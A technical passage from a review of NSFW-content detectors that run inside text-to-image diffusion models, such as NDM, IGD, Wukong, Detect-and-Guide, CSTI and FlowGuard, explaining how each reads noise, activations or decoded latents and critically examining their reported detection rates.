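Because PCA does not use the labels, the method can work only if the difference between sexual and harmless prompts is among the largest sources of variation in the noise. Sun and colleagues fitted the detector on 500 sexual I2P prompts and 500 MSCOCO captions, so that variation may partly reflect other differences between the two collections.

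For detection, they also raised the guidance scale from 7.5 to 12.5. The predictions with and without the prompt contain almost the same copy of the noisy latent, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the copy and leaves the prompt's contribution. Guidance multiplies only this difference, so the higher scale makes the prompt's contribution 1.67 times as large without amplifying the copy of the latent.

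Fitting the detector requires only stored noise arrays. Users download two sets of these arrays before running the program, according to the GitHub page *NDM* by lorraine021.

### NDM's results

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on 931 sexual prompts from I2P, as well as on adversarial prompts.

| Method | Sexual I2P prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 39.6% | 0.0004 seconds |
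| Latent Guard | 30.6% | 7.0 seconds |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 41.2% | 12.3 seconds |
| CLIP Score (compares the finished picture with text) | 70.4% | 30.0 seconds |
| NDM | 93.8% | 0.95 seconds |

The two methods that check finished pictures can only run after generation ends, which explains most of their time. Latent Guard's seven seconds presumably include other work, since its developers measured about a millisecond per prompt.

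The 93.8% is a TPR, and the comparison gives no matching FPR, so we can't tell how much of NDM's lead comes from a lower threshold. Indirect evidence suggests that NDM rarely flags everyday captions. Sun and colleagues generated pictures from 1,000 MSCOCO captions with NDM's steering switched on and compared them with the unprotected model's pictures using FID, a measure that is zero when two sets of pictures have the same statistics. NDM scored 0.3, while methods that alter every generation scored above 50. Since NDM alters only the pictures it flags, it must have flagged few of these captions.

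The test prompts probably overlap with the training prompts. Sun and colleagues trained on 500 sexual prompts from I2P and tested on 931 prompts, the same number that I2P has in its sexual category. Unless they removed the overlap, more than half of the test prompts were also used for training. This may not inflate the results much, because the detector uses the labels to fit only a few numbers. Sun and colleagues also ran three trials of each method and reported the best one, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

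The paper's overall average for NDM, 95.1%, is not very informative. The same column gives CLIP Score an average of 68.4%, which is lower than all four individual results listed for it, so the column must include other data or contain an error.

Without safeguards, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a sexual picture for 60.7% of the I2P prompts, according to the NudeNet classifier. NDM flagged 93.8% of the prompts, so at least 33% of all the prompts were flagged even though their pictures passed NudeNet. NudeNet may have missed some sexual pictures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that NDM mostly recognizes a type of prompt and is much less able to predict the particular picture that the seed will produce.

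### What first-step noise can contain

NDM's input is the noise predicted while the latent is still purely random, so any information in that prediction must come from the prompt or the random latent.

The prompt contributes the average picture x̄_0, which at the first step is close to an average of everything the model might draw for that prompt. For a landscape, it might be light at the top and dark at the bottom, and for a nude it might have skin tones in the middle. A detector can learn such patterns, which are nearly the same for every seed.

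The tests with ten seeds per prompt showed that the starting noise also influences the picture's content. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect with sexual prompts. They cite earlier work in which researchers swapped seeds partway through generation and found that the initial noise strongly affected the content, while later changes had little effect. *Beyond Randomness* (2025) reports that starting noise contains "rich semantic information", which its method can erase and replace. *The Silent Assistant* (2025) describes a library that links noise samples to features of the resulting pictures, such as colour, shape and subject, and that works across models.

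The training procedure may be one reason pure noise can have such effects. Even at the noise level of the first step, a training example contains a faint trace of a real picture, with a weight of about 0.08. The trace is too weak to see in any single value, but averaging over a region of 32 by 32 positions reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.03, so a large bright or dark area stands out. The network can therefore learn to estimate rough layout from regional averages. When generation starts from pure noise, some regions have a slightly high or low average by chance, and the network treats these differences as traces of a picture.

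So the first prediction can contain hints about the picture a particular seed will produce. NDM probably discards most of them, because its two PCA directions capture what varies most across the training prompts, while random differences between seeds are spread over thousands of directions. If Sun and colleagues used the same seed for all the training prompts, the detector could not have learned anything about seeds.

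This makes a first-step detector more like a prompt filter than its position inside the generator suggests, although its input comes from the generator. By step 5 the latent has begun to take shape, so IGD has more information about the individual picture. However, Yang and colleagues labelled their test examples by the collection each prompt came from, without checking the pictures, so their results can't show whether IGD uses that information.

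### Newer models and an outside test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended their NDM detector in *UniNDM*, which they announced on the project's GitHub page in November 2025 and described in a paper in July 2026. UniNDM keeps the same basic design, a lightweight classifier of early predicted noise, and adds a theoretical argument for why early noise works best. According to this argument, "semantic concentration" in the predicted noise increases with the square of the timestep. Timesteps here count the noise level, so generation starts with the highest ones.

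The theory fits the NDM plots, in which the groups merge over time. It fits IGD less well, because IGD's accuracy falls after step 5 but almost fully recovers by step 50. The two classifiers may depend on different information. A linear detector with two PCA directions needs one dominant difference between the groups, while a larger network can also use details that appear later in the predicted noise.

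UniNDM also covers diffusion transformers. Most of the changes for transformers are to steering, because these models lack the separate cross-attention maps that NDM adjusts. Huang and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier safety methods on both kinds of model. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) offers some independent support for early detection in transformers. It classified features from the attention layers instead of the predicted noise, and these also separated safe from risky content best in the early steps, though accuracy was still around 94% at the last step.

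The best outside evidence on IGD comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. They tested IGD as one of six baselines on five generators, adapting it where the architecture required it. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts. The table shows IGD's TPR on plain I2P prompts at this 5% FPR.

| Generator | Network | Nudity | Violence |
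|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 96.83% | 77.28% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 95.45% | 72.87% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | 89.36% | 76.82% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Transformer | 84.13% | 71.83% |
| Z-Image | Transformer | 92.25% | 82.87% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardT2I caught 50.08% of the nudity prompts and 17.65% of the violence prompts at the same FPR, so IGD's advantage over prompt filters also appears in an independent test. Li and colleagues had a reason to favor their own method, which scored higher than IGD in all ten of these comparisons, but little reason to exaggerate IGD's lead over the filters.

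Their results differ from those of Yang and colleagues in two ways. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, IGD caught over 95% of unsafe prompts at 5% FPR, whereas in the original test it caught that many sexual prompts only at 26% FPR. For violence, it missed more than a quarter of the prompts, whereas in the original test it performed almost equally well on both categories. The choice of prompts and training examples probably accounts for much of the difference, so neither set of figures reliably predicts how IGD would perform on a provider's actual traffic.

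The lower nudity score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is somewhat surprising. This model uses flow matching, and in the notation of the first section, its predicted velocity is approximately (x_t − x̄_0)/t. At the start, where t = 1, the average picture has a weight of 1 instead of 0.08, so a classifier that reads the velocity directly should receive a much stronger signal. However, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the model's latent has 262,144 values, 16 times as many as IGD's original input, so a fully connected classifier needs 16 times as many weights in its first layer.

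## Reading the activations inside the network

IGD and NDM classify the network's output. Wukong, Detect-and-Guide (DAG) and CSTI ("conditional semantic trajectory interception") instead read the activations that the network computes to produce that output. The network computes millions of activations at every step, and the three methods use different ones and train different parts of the detector.

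### Why look before the output

Early in generation, the predicted noise is mostly a copy of the noisy latent, with only a slight shift due to the picture's content.

The middle of a U-Net doesn't need to hold this copy of the noise, because the direct links between the network's two halves can carry fine detail, including noise, past the middle block. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the middle block works on an 8 by 8 grid, with 1,280 values, called channels, at each position. Each position covers 64 by 64 pixels of the picture, so this layout is better suited to representing broad facts about a region, such as whether it shows bare skin, than the noise in individual latent values.

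Studies of image recognition suggest the same. *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023) used linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a network's frozen activations, to recognise objects in small photographs. The probes worked best on activations from the middle of the U-Net's upsampling half. *LayerSync* (2025) similarly found that activations in a diffusion transformer became more useful for classification with depth until shortly before the last blocks, which mainly convert the result back into latent form.

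Neither study tested early detection. The U-Net probes worked best on images with little noise, but a detector at step 5 or 10 has to work with very noisy ones. The best layer also varied with the dataset and the model.

*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) draws on the wider literature on probes to caution that finding information in a network does not prove that the network uses it. This may not matter to a provider as long as the detector works on new prompts. But a detector that relies on a side effect of typical unsafe prompts might miss an unusual prompt that produces the same picture without that side effect.

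### How Wukong uses seven words as queries

During Stable Diffusion's tenth denoising step, Wukong takes the features that enter the last cross-attention layer in the upsampling half of the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion XL, the study's default model, these features form a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 positions.

Liu, Zhang and Long reversed the usual roles in cross-attention. The names of the seven unsafe categories supply the queries, and the image positions supply the keys and values:

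F = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q = W_key · E,  K = W_query · φ,  V = W_V · φ

Here E holds the seven category names, encoded by Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and φ holds the image features. W_key and W_query are the U-Net's key and query matrices, which stay frozen. Two of the category names needed more than one token, so Liu, Zhang and Long shortened "illegal activity" to "illegal" and replaced "self-harm" with "wound".

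Q·Kᵀ makes the same comparison that the generator would make if the prompt contained the word, because the words and positions pass through the same matrices as during generation. However, Wukong applies the softmax across the positions for each category, whereas the generator applies it across the words of the prompt for each position. If there were only three positions, with scores of 4, 1 and 1 for "sexual", the softmax would give them weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the features for that category would come almost entirely from the first position.

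The attention weights add up to 1 even if the picture contains nothing sexual, so they can locate the most relevant region but can't establish whether its content is unsafe. Wukong classifies the content with a small trained head of normalisation, feed-forward and prediction layers, which outputs a probability for each of the seven categories. Generation stops if any probability exceeds 0.5.

The paper is unclear about whether W_V is trained. It introduces W_V as a new trainable matrix, but later lists only the feed-forward and prediction layers as trainable and recommends computing F in advance to save time. F changes whenever W_V changes, so the two descriptions can't both be right.

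GPT-4o-mini produced the training labels by judging the finished pictures for the Wukong-Demons dataset. Each picture has seven yes-or-no labels, and the training loss adds up the errors on all seven. Liu, Zhang and Long trained on 70% of the dataset's prompts, about 5,350, and added an equal number of MSCOCO captions as harmless examples.

### Wukong's results

Liu, Zhang and Long used I2P and CoPro only for testing. The table compares Wukong with OpenAI's moderation service, the best of the seven prompt filters.

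| Test set | Wukong, AUROC | Wukong, accuracy | OpenAI moderation, AUROC | OpenAI moderation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong-Demons | 0.9547 | 94.52% | 0.7829 | 76.09% |
| I2P | 0.8765 | 85.82% | 0.8183 | 74.89% |
| CoPro | 0.9357 | 92.31% | 0.8379 | 75.59% |

I2P is probably the best guide to how Wukong would perform in practice, because its prompts come from real users rather than a language model. Wukong's AUROC is 0.06 higher than the moderation service's on I2P, compared with 0.17 higher on Wukong-Demons.

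Some of Wukong's lead over the moderation service may come from the labels. Wukong trained on labels from the same kind of labeller as the test set, so it could have picked up that labeller's habits, while the moderation service had no such training. The comparison with Latent Guard is also doubtful, because Latent Guard's AUROC and recall are identical to four decimal places on all three datasets. Computing both from yes-or-no answers instead of scores would explain the match, and doing so usually makes the AUROC too low.

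Accuracy is not very informative here either. Only 21% of the CoPro pictures were unsafe, so a filter that never flagged anything would be correct about 79% of the time, more often than any of the seven prompt filters. Liu, Zhang and Long don't report a false positive rate.

Wukong performed about as well on other U-Net models. Its AUROC changed by less than 0.006 on every dataset when Stable Diffusion 2.1 or 1.5 replaced XL. The features and word vectors differ in size between these models, so each model needs its own trained head.

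Wukong also identified the kind of unsafe content fairly reliably. Its most probable category was correct for 94% of Wukong-Demons, 83% of I2P and 92% of CoPro. IGD did much worse at a similar task, with 67% for its best unsafe category, but the scoring was different because Wukong's prediction counted as correct if it matched any category that applied to the picture.

### What Wukong loses without each part

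Liu, Zhang and Long removed one part of Wukong at a time and measured the AUROC again.

| Version | Wukong-Demons | I2P | CoPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9547 | 0.8765 | 0.9357 |
| Trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" | 0.8928 | 0.8421 | 0.9026 |
| Average over all positions instead of attention | 0.8651 | 0.8046 | 0.8494 |
| No feed-forward layers | 0.7813 | 0.7245 | 0.7561 |

Using attention instead of averaging raises the score by between 0.07 and 0.09. If the unsafe part of a picture covers 5% of the positions, averaging over all positions gives it only 5% of the weight, while attention can give it most. Averaging also gives all seven categories the same features.

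Training with separate categories also helped, even though the final decision is only whether to stop. Wounds and sex acts look very different, so they may be easier to learn separately than as a single class.

The feed-forward layers matter most. Without them, Wukong did no better than OpenAI's moderation service on Wukong's own dataset and clearly worse on the other two. The activations may contain the relevant information, but Wukong needs trained layers to extract it.

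The ablations don't apply the same head to the predicted noise or to another layer, so they don't test the main reason for looking inside the network and can't show whether the last cross-attention layer is a good choice.

### How DAG learns better words

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also compared words with image positions, but it trained the words' embeddings and used no classifier. The researchers wanted to remove sexual content while changing as little else as possible, so they had to locate that content.

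Li, Zhang and colleagues started with the phrase "nude person". At any step, the program can compute the cross-attention between this phrase and the image, even if the user's prompt contains neither word. This produces a map that should be bright where the picture shows a nude person, but the bright area spread into the background, and in one example it covered a cat. They attribute the cat result to the broad meaning of "nude", since a cat wears no clothes, and the spread to the text encoder, which mixes information about the whole phrase into every token.

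DAG therefore adjusts the vectors for the phrase until the maps improve. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the adjusted vectors guideline tokens. They need only eight training pictures:

1. They generated five unsafe pictures and three safe ones in several styles, including photographs, paintings and sculptures. Some of the pictures show cats or dogs.
2. An automatic segmentation tool outlined the exposed parts of each body and left out areas such as the face and hair. The safe pictures received an empty outline.
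3. They stored the U-Net's activations from all 50 denoising steps and computed attention maps from them.
4. They changed the token vectors to bring the maps closer to the outlines, and left the U-Net as it was.

For each pixel, the error is

−[y · log(a) + (1 − y) · log(1 − a)]

where y is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and a is the value of the map, between 0 and 1. A pixel on the cat should be 0. If the map gives it 0.9, the error is 2.3, and if the map gives it 0.1, the error is about 0.1.

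Eight pictures may be enough because every pixel at every step is a training example, and the vectors to be learned contain only 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers if "nude" and "person" take one token each. But the examples are far from independent, and five unsafe pictures can't cover every pose or style. Li, Zhang and colleagues show maps that also work on new pictures, but they don't count how often the maps fail.

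DAG uses only the attention layers with grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 positions. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had the program learn a weight for each layer, the finer grids got lower weights, and the researchers judged the 64 by 64 layers too noisy. Wukong works well with features taken at 64 by 64 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its trained head apparently works despite the noise.

DAG decides whether a picture contains nudity by checking for map values above 0.5. The phrase "a nude wall" produced only a few such values. The paper describes rescaling the maps to run from 0 to 1. If DAG rescales each map separately, every map reaches 1 somewhere, so a single high value shouldn't be enough for a flag, and the decision has to depend on the size of the high-value area. Judging by the paper's examples, the map from one denoising step appears to be sufficient.

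The method extends to other things that a person can outline in a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained tokens for blood and weapons with three labelled pictures per concept, then combined the maps by taking the highest value at each position. The method would be harder to apply to hate or harassment, which often depend on the meaning of a scene rather than on any one object.

*Detect-and-Guide* measures how well the complete system removes nudity but gives no detection rates. On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, the exposed body parts found by NudeNet fell from 1,070 to 86. The maps must have been right fairly often to achieve this, but the reduction also depends on the steering that follows.

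DAG needs separate cross-attention layers, which Flux doesn't have. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead find unsafe areas in Flux by comparing image patches with other image patches. They generated two unsafe pictures and stored the attention outputs from a middle block for 29 patches inside the unsafe areas. During a new generation, the program compares each patch's output from the same block with the stored ones and marks the patch as unsafe if the average similarity is above a threshold. In their analysis of ten prompts, the text had most of its influence on the image during the first three of 28 steps, which would explain why the method can find unsafe areas early. Like *Detect-and-Guide*, the paper measures how well unsafe content is removed, not how accurately it is detected.

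### How CSTI subtracts the unprompted pass

Li, Wu and colleagues built CSTI on the two runs of the network that classifier-free guidance needs at every step, one with the prompt and one without. They record the activations of one block near the middle of the network in both, and subtract:

D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

As in guidance, the subtraction removes much of what comes from the noise and leaves the effect of the prompt. The noise's contribution cancels only approximately, because the network isn't linear and the prompt can change how the network processes the noise.

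D still has one value per channel at every position. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers, the mean over all N positions and the root mean square (RMS):

mean = (1/N) · Σ D

RMS = √((1/N) · Σ D²)

The paper's formula also adds a tiny constant under the root for numerical stability. Suppose a network has two channels and four positions, and every activation without the prompt is 1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean | RMS |
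|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, with prompt | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Channel A, difference | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Channel B, with prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | | |
| Channel B, difference | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

CSTI would describe this step with four numbers: a mean of 1 and an RMS of 1.41 for channel A, and a mean of 0 and an RMS of 1 for channel B. The mean alone would miss the prompt's effect on channel B, where the increases and decreases cancel. The RMS doesn't show the direction of a change, so channel A's would be the same if the prompt had lowered the activations by 2 instead of raising them.

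Neither number depends on where the changes occur. If channel A had changed at positions 3 and 4, both numbers would be the same. Unlike IGD, CSTI therefore doesn't have to learn separate cases for different parts of the picture, but it can't locate the unsafe content.

CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 and makes one decision after step 15. The toy network would produce 12 numbers in total. A U-Net with 1,280 channels in its middle block would produce 2 × 3 × 1,280 = 7,680.

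The program puts all the numbers on a common scale, reduces them to 128 with PCA and fits a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum. In the toy example, suppose the fitted score for a single step is

2 × (mean of A) + 1 × (RMS of B) − 2

The prompt in the table scores 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A prompt with a mean of 0.2 for channel A and an RMS of 0.3 for channel B scores −1.3. A threshold of 0 would flag the first prompt and pass the second. CSTI sets its actual threshold using a separate set of harmless prompts.

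Li, Wu and colleagues fitted each detector on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless examples, none of them adversarial. They weighted the examples so both groups counted equally. Because CSTI uses 128 PCA directions instead of NDM's two, it can use much smaller differences between the groups.

Each combination of generator and concept needs its own detector. The study covers two concepts, nudity and violence, on five generators, so it needs ten detectors. Covering all seven NSFW categories on the same generators would require 35.

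### Which layer, which statistics, which classifier

The layer comparison in the CSTI study is the best evidence that the middle of the network is a good place to read activations. For nudity on Stable Diffusion XL, the TPR at 5% FPR rose from 73.57% at the earliest layer tested to 97.62% at the middle block. For violence on the transformer Z-Image, it rose from 42.41% at the first layer to 95.50% at layer 14. These figures are averages over several prompt collections, including adversarial ones. The best layer varied between generators and concepts, so a provider would have to repeat the comparison for its own model.

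The comparison shows that the middle layers work better than the early ones. It does not include the predicted noise, so it does not show how much information the network's output loses.

Combining the two statistics also made a large difference.

| Numbers kept for each channel | TPR at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85.93% | 0.9170 |
| RMS | 82.56% | 0.8846 |
| Both | 94.50% | 0.9802 |

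At this threshold, the detector misses 14% of unsafe prompts with the mean alone and 5.5% with both. The ablations don't include a version without the subtraction, which is the central idea of the method, so its contribution is unknown.

Li, Wu and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and a random forest in place of logistic regression. Logistic regression had the highest average TPR, at 96.5% for nudity and 92.5% for violence. They conclude that a simple linear classifier is enough to extract the safety information. With only 400 training examples, more flexible classifiers easily overfit, so the ranking could change with a larger training set.

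This result seems to conflict with the Wukong ablations, where removing the feed-forward layers hurt performance most, but the two detectors have different tasks. A CSTI detector looks for one concept and only has to recognise unsafe prompts, whether or not the resulting picture is unsafe. Wukong covers seven categories and predicts the verdict on a particular picture. CSTI is also not entirely linear, because the RMS squares the differences before the classifier receives them.

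### The three detectors on the same plain prompts

Li, Wu and colleagues ran Wukong and the detection part of DAG alongside CSTI. The table shows the TPR on plain I2P prompts at 5% FPR, the same measure as in the earlier IGD table.

| Generator | Wukong: nudity / violence | DAG: nudity / violence | CSTI: nudity / violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 86.71% / 76.78% | 87.09% / 23.27% | 98.51% / 83.07% |
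| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90.08% / 84.32% | 91.43% / 29.89% | 99.25% / 84.66% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 92.99% / 74.92% | 65.88% / 31.65% | 100.00% / 84.27% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 82.70% / 75.67% | 79.17% / 31.90% | 95.07% / 85.65% |
| Z-Image | 79.22% / 70.98% | 94.87% / 28.92% | 96.27% / 91.67% |

CSTI has the best result in every row, but its own developers ran the test. It also decides later than Wukong, at step 15 instead of step 10, and combines three readings.

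Detectors that read activations inside the network are not always better. IGD, which uses only the predicted noise from step 5, caught more unsafe prompts than Wukong in seven of these ten comparisons. The test may be somewhat unfair to Wukong, since it measures how well a detector catches unsafe prompts, and Wukong was designed to predict unsafe pictures. The last two generators are transformers, which Liu, Zhang and Long left to future work, so those results also depend on how Li, Wu and colleagues adapted Wukong to them.

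DAG did reasonably well on nudity but missed more than two thirds of the violence prompts on every generator. It was designed to find a visible attribute of a visible object. A violent scene may contain blood or a weapon, but it may also show one person threatening another, with nothing for a map to highlight.

### Models without an unprompted pass

CSTI needs a run without the prompt, and many fast generators no longer perform one. Developers make these generators by distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a slower one. FLUX.1-dev, for example, was trained to produce the guided prediction in a single run. Other models were trained to finish in far fewer steps. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, Choi and Yoon (2026) worked with four-step and eight-step versions of Flux, neither of which has a step 10 or 15. All five generators in the CSTI study used 50 steps and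 ordinary guidance, so its results don't apply directly to distilled models.

One solution would be to run the network a second time, without the prompt, only at the steps where the detector needs it. Yang, Li and colleagues measured 19 seconds per picture for FLUX.1-dev with 28 steps, and 31 seconds for a safety method that runs the network twice at every step. Each extra run took about 0.43 seconds, so three would add 1.3 seconds, or 7%. In a four-step model, one extra run would add about a quarter to the denoising time.

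The difference may no longer be useful. If the distillation used few or no empty prompts, the model's activations for an empty prompt may not be a sensible baseline. The provider would at least have to refit the detector.

A detector could also skip the subtraction and read only the prompted run, as Wukong, DAG and IGD do. Some evidence suggests that activations in distilled models are readable. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites earlier work that trained sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into individual concepts, on the single-step model SDXL Turbo. Yang, Li and colleagues also found that attention in FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled version of Flux, shifts from text to image much as it does in FLUX.1-dev.

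Few-step models also give a detector fewer moments to choose from. Choi and Yoon argue that many steering methods fail in these models because they rely on a series of small corrections. A detector avoids that problem because it needs to make only one decision. But if the noise levels are evenly spaced, a detector for a four-step model must either use the first step, when the latent is still pure noise, or wait until step 2, when a quarter of the denoising is complete. Step 2 has the same noise level as a point between steps 13 and 14 of a 50-step model.

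## Turning the unfinished latent into a picture and judging it

Another group of detectors turns the intermediate state into a rough picture and classifies the picture. Recognising nudity or blood in an image is a familiar task for a classifier, and it doesn't have to learn how they show up in a network's noise or activations. How well this works depends on how much is visible in the unfinished picture.

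### How poor the early pictures are

A program can decode the noisy latent directly, or subtract the predicted noise first and decode the resulting clean-latent estimate. The table shows the difficulty with each, using Stable Diffusion's standard schedule. The two weights come from the mixing formula, and their ratio is how much the clean-latent estimate magnifies an error in the predicted noise.

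| Step of 50 | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

The factor is about 10 when ā_t reaches 0.01, between steps 3 and 4, and falls to 2.3 by step 20. The noisy latent improves more slowly, and at step 20 it still contains more than twice as much noise as picture.

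Early clean-latent estimates can still be useful because they show the overall layout. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses them to steer Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 away from unsafe content. *InGuard* shows an example from Z-Image-Turbo, which needs only nine steps. By the third or fourth, the decoded estimate shows a recognisable scene, while the decoded latent is still visibly noisy.

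In flow-matching models, the estimate is x_t − t · v. Since t is never more than 1, an error in the predicted velocity v doesn't grow. The first estimates are still blurred, though. They may be clear enough to recognise a nude figure that fills the frame, but probably not a small wound or a hateful symbol on a sleeve.

### FlowGuard's linear decoder

Yang, Pan and colleagues built FlowGuard, published in April 2026, to protect several generators with one classifier. It decodes the noisy latent, not the clean-latent estimate. The generator's own VAE decoder could do this, but it is a large network, and running it at several steps takes time and memory. FlowGuard replaces it with a linear map,

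x̂ = W · z + b

where z is the latent and x̂ is a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The smallest version of the map has only 12 parameters. A latent with four values per position needs 4 × 3 = 12 weights to produce a red, a green and a blue value, so this version presumably turns each latent position into one pixel. The largest version has about 310,000 parameters.

To fit the map, the program decodes some latents with the VAE decoder and chooses W and b to minimise the squared difference between the map's pictures and the decoder's. This needs no safety labels. Yang and colleagues report that 100 pairs of latents and pictures are enough for recognisable results, though their experiments used 2,000 per generator. The map's pictures are blurrier than the decoder's, and their colours are somewhat off.

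The paper justifies the shortcut with a bound. If the classifier's score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the picture, then replacing the decoder changes the score by at most L times the decoding error. However, L can be very large for a neural network, so the bound guarantees little unless L is known. The classifier's accuracy on these pictures is better evidence.

Because the map is linear, it decodes the picture and the noise separately and adds the results:

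W · x_t + b = √ā_t · W · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · W · ε + b

The output is a faint picture under coloured static. FlowGuard reduces the static with a low-pass filter, which splits the picture into waves, removes those finer than a cutoff and recombines the rest. Static has equal power in waves of every size, while most of a picture's power is in the broad ones. A filter that keeps an eighth of the waves therefore keeps about an eighth of the static's power but most of the picture's. Removing too many waves also blurs the content. Yang and colleagues tried two filter settings. Both worked better than no filter, and the one that kept more detail worked best.

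### Training from late steps to early ones

The classifier is a vision transformer, a standard image network, already trained to classify photographs. Yang and colleagues trained it further in four stages. The first stage used pictures from steps 30 to 49, which are fairly clean, and the last used steps 20 to 30. This order is meant to teach the classifier what unsafe content looks like before teaching it to recognise that content through noise. A second term in the training loss, weighted at only 0.01, penalises the classifier for giving different scores to two steps of the same run.

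Every step has the same label as the finished picture, so FlowGuard learns to predict how the picture will turn out, even when a viewer could not yet tell. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, labelled the training pictures, and people labelled the test pictures.

With all four training stages, F1 rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps to 0.95 at the end. A version trained only at fixed noise levels peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 at step 49. Yang and colleagues credit the staged training for the difference. But the simpler version apparently had few or no late steps in its training data, which could explain its low score at those steps. Training both versions on the same pictures, with the order shuffled for one, would have been a better test.

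### Nine generators at step 20

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures from five generators and tested it on nine. They fitted only the linear map for the four new generators. The table shows results at step 20 of 50. The false positive rates and the last column follow from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall, which together determine what share of the test pictures were unsafe.

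| Generator | TPR | FPR | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used in training** | | | | |
| PixArt | 94% | 21% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Flux 1 | 92% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Flux 2 | 90% | 16% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89% | 18% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 88% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| **New** | | | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 66% | 16% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-Image | 87% | 28% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
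| Z-Image | 85% | 8% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 65% | 8% | 0.74 | 0.60 |

According to its abstract, FlowGuard outperforms existing methods by over 30% in F1. The three baselines are an image classifier called Falconsai and two vision-language models, all made for ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues ran them on the noisy step-20 pictures without retraining. Falconsai's reported recall is 100% for every generator and its precision equals its accuracy, so on these figures it flagged every picture. It still scored an F1 of 0.7310 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, against 0.7387 for FlowGuard, because F1 doesn't count the harmless pictures that a detector correctly lets through. On the same generator, FlowGuard's accuracy was 80%, against 58% for Falconsai.

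FlowGuard improves F1 over the best baseline for each of the nine generators, with relative gains ranging from 1% to 35%. The gain exceeds 30% for only three generators. The average F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.85, or by about 22%.

Even this comparison is unreliable, because the baselines' figures don't fit the same test set. FlowGuard's results imply that 42% of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures were unsafe, so a detector would be 42% accurate if it flagged everything and 58% accurate if it passed everything. Falconsai's reported accuracy is 58%, so its precision and recall may refer to safe pictures, not unsafe ones. For Qwen-Image, the paper lists 496 of 696 pictures as unsafe, or 71%. FlowGuard's results match that share, but Falconsai's imply that about half were unsafe.

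The last column of the table avoids this problem. By that measure, FlowGuard's gain ranges from 0.04 on Stable Diffusion XL to 0.29 on Flux 1. This is good evidence that step-20 pictures contain usable information, at least for most generators. Yang and colleagues don't compare FlowGuard with IGD or Wukong, and they say explicitly that they don't claim to outperform either.

### How slow is the VAE decoder?

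FlowGuard's abstract also reports that the linear map cuts decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. The 8.1 seconds looks far too high for a single picture, given the measurements in *InGuard*. There, one pass through the VAE encoder, the decoder's counterpart, took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and generating a whole picture with Z-Image-Turbo took about 5 seconds.

Yang and colleagues report about 8 seconds for one picture and nearly 50 seconds for a batch of 50, so each additional picture took less than a second. Most of the 8 seconds was probably setup, such as loading the decoder, which a provider would not repeat at every check. If so, the linear map would save less than a second per picture in regular use.

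The memory saving of over 97% applies to large batches, where the VAE decoder needed about 28,000 MiB and the linear map less than 500. For a single picture, the decoder needed about 3,100 MiB, so the saving is roughly 84% or more. For a provider that decodes many pictures at once, the memory saved may matter more than the time saved.

### InGuard's prompt stage

InGuard, which a team at Alibaba published in September 2026, checks both the encoded prompt and the clean-latent estimate. It covers pornography, gore and five copyrighted cartoon characters, so only part of it concerns NSFW content.

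The prompt check averages the vectors that the generator's own text encoder produces for each token and passes the average to a small neural network. The network rates pornography and gore on scales from 0 to 5 and identifies any of the five characters. It has between 6 and 16 million parameters, depending on the generator, compared with 282 million for a separate text classifier called mE5. It predicted the exact pornography level for 93% to 94% of prompts, compared with 91% for mE5.

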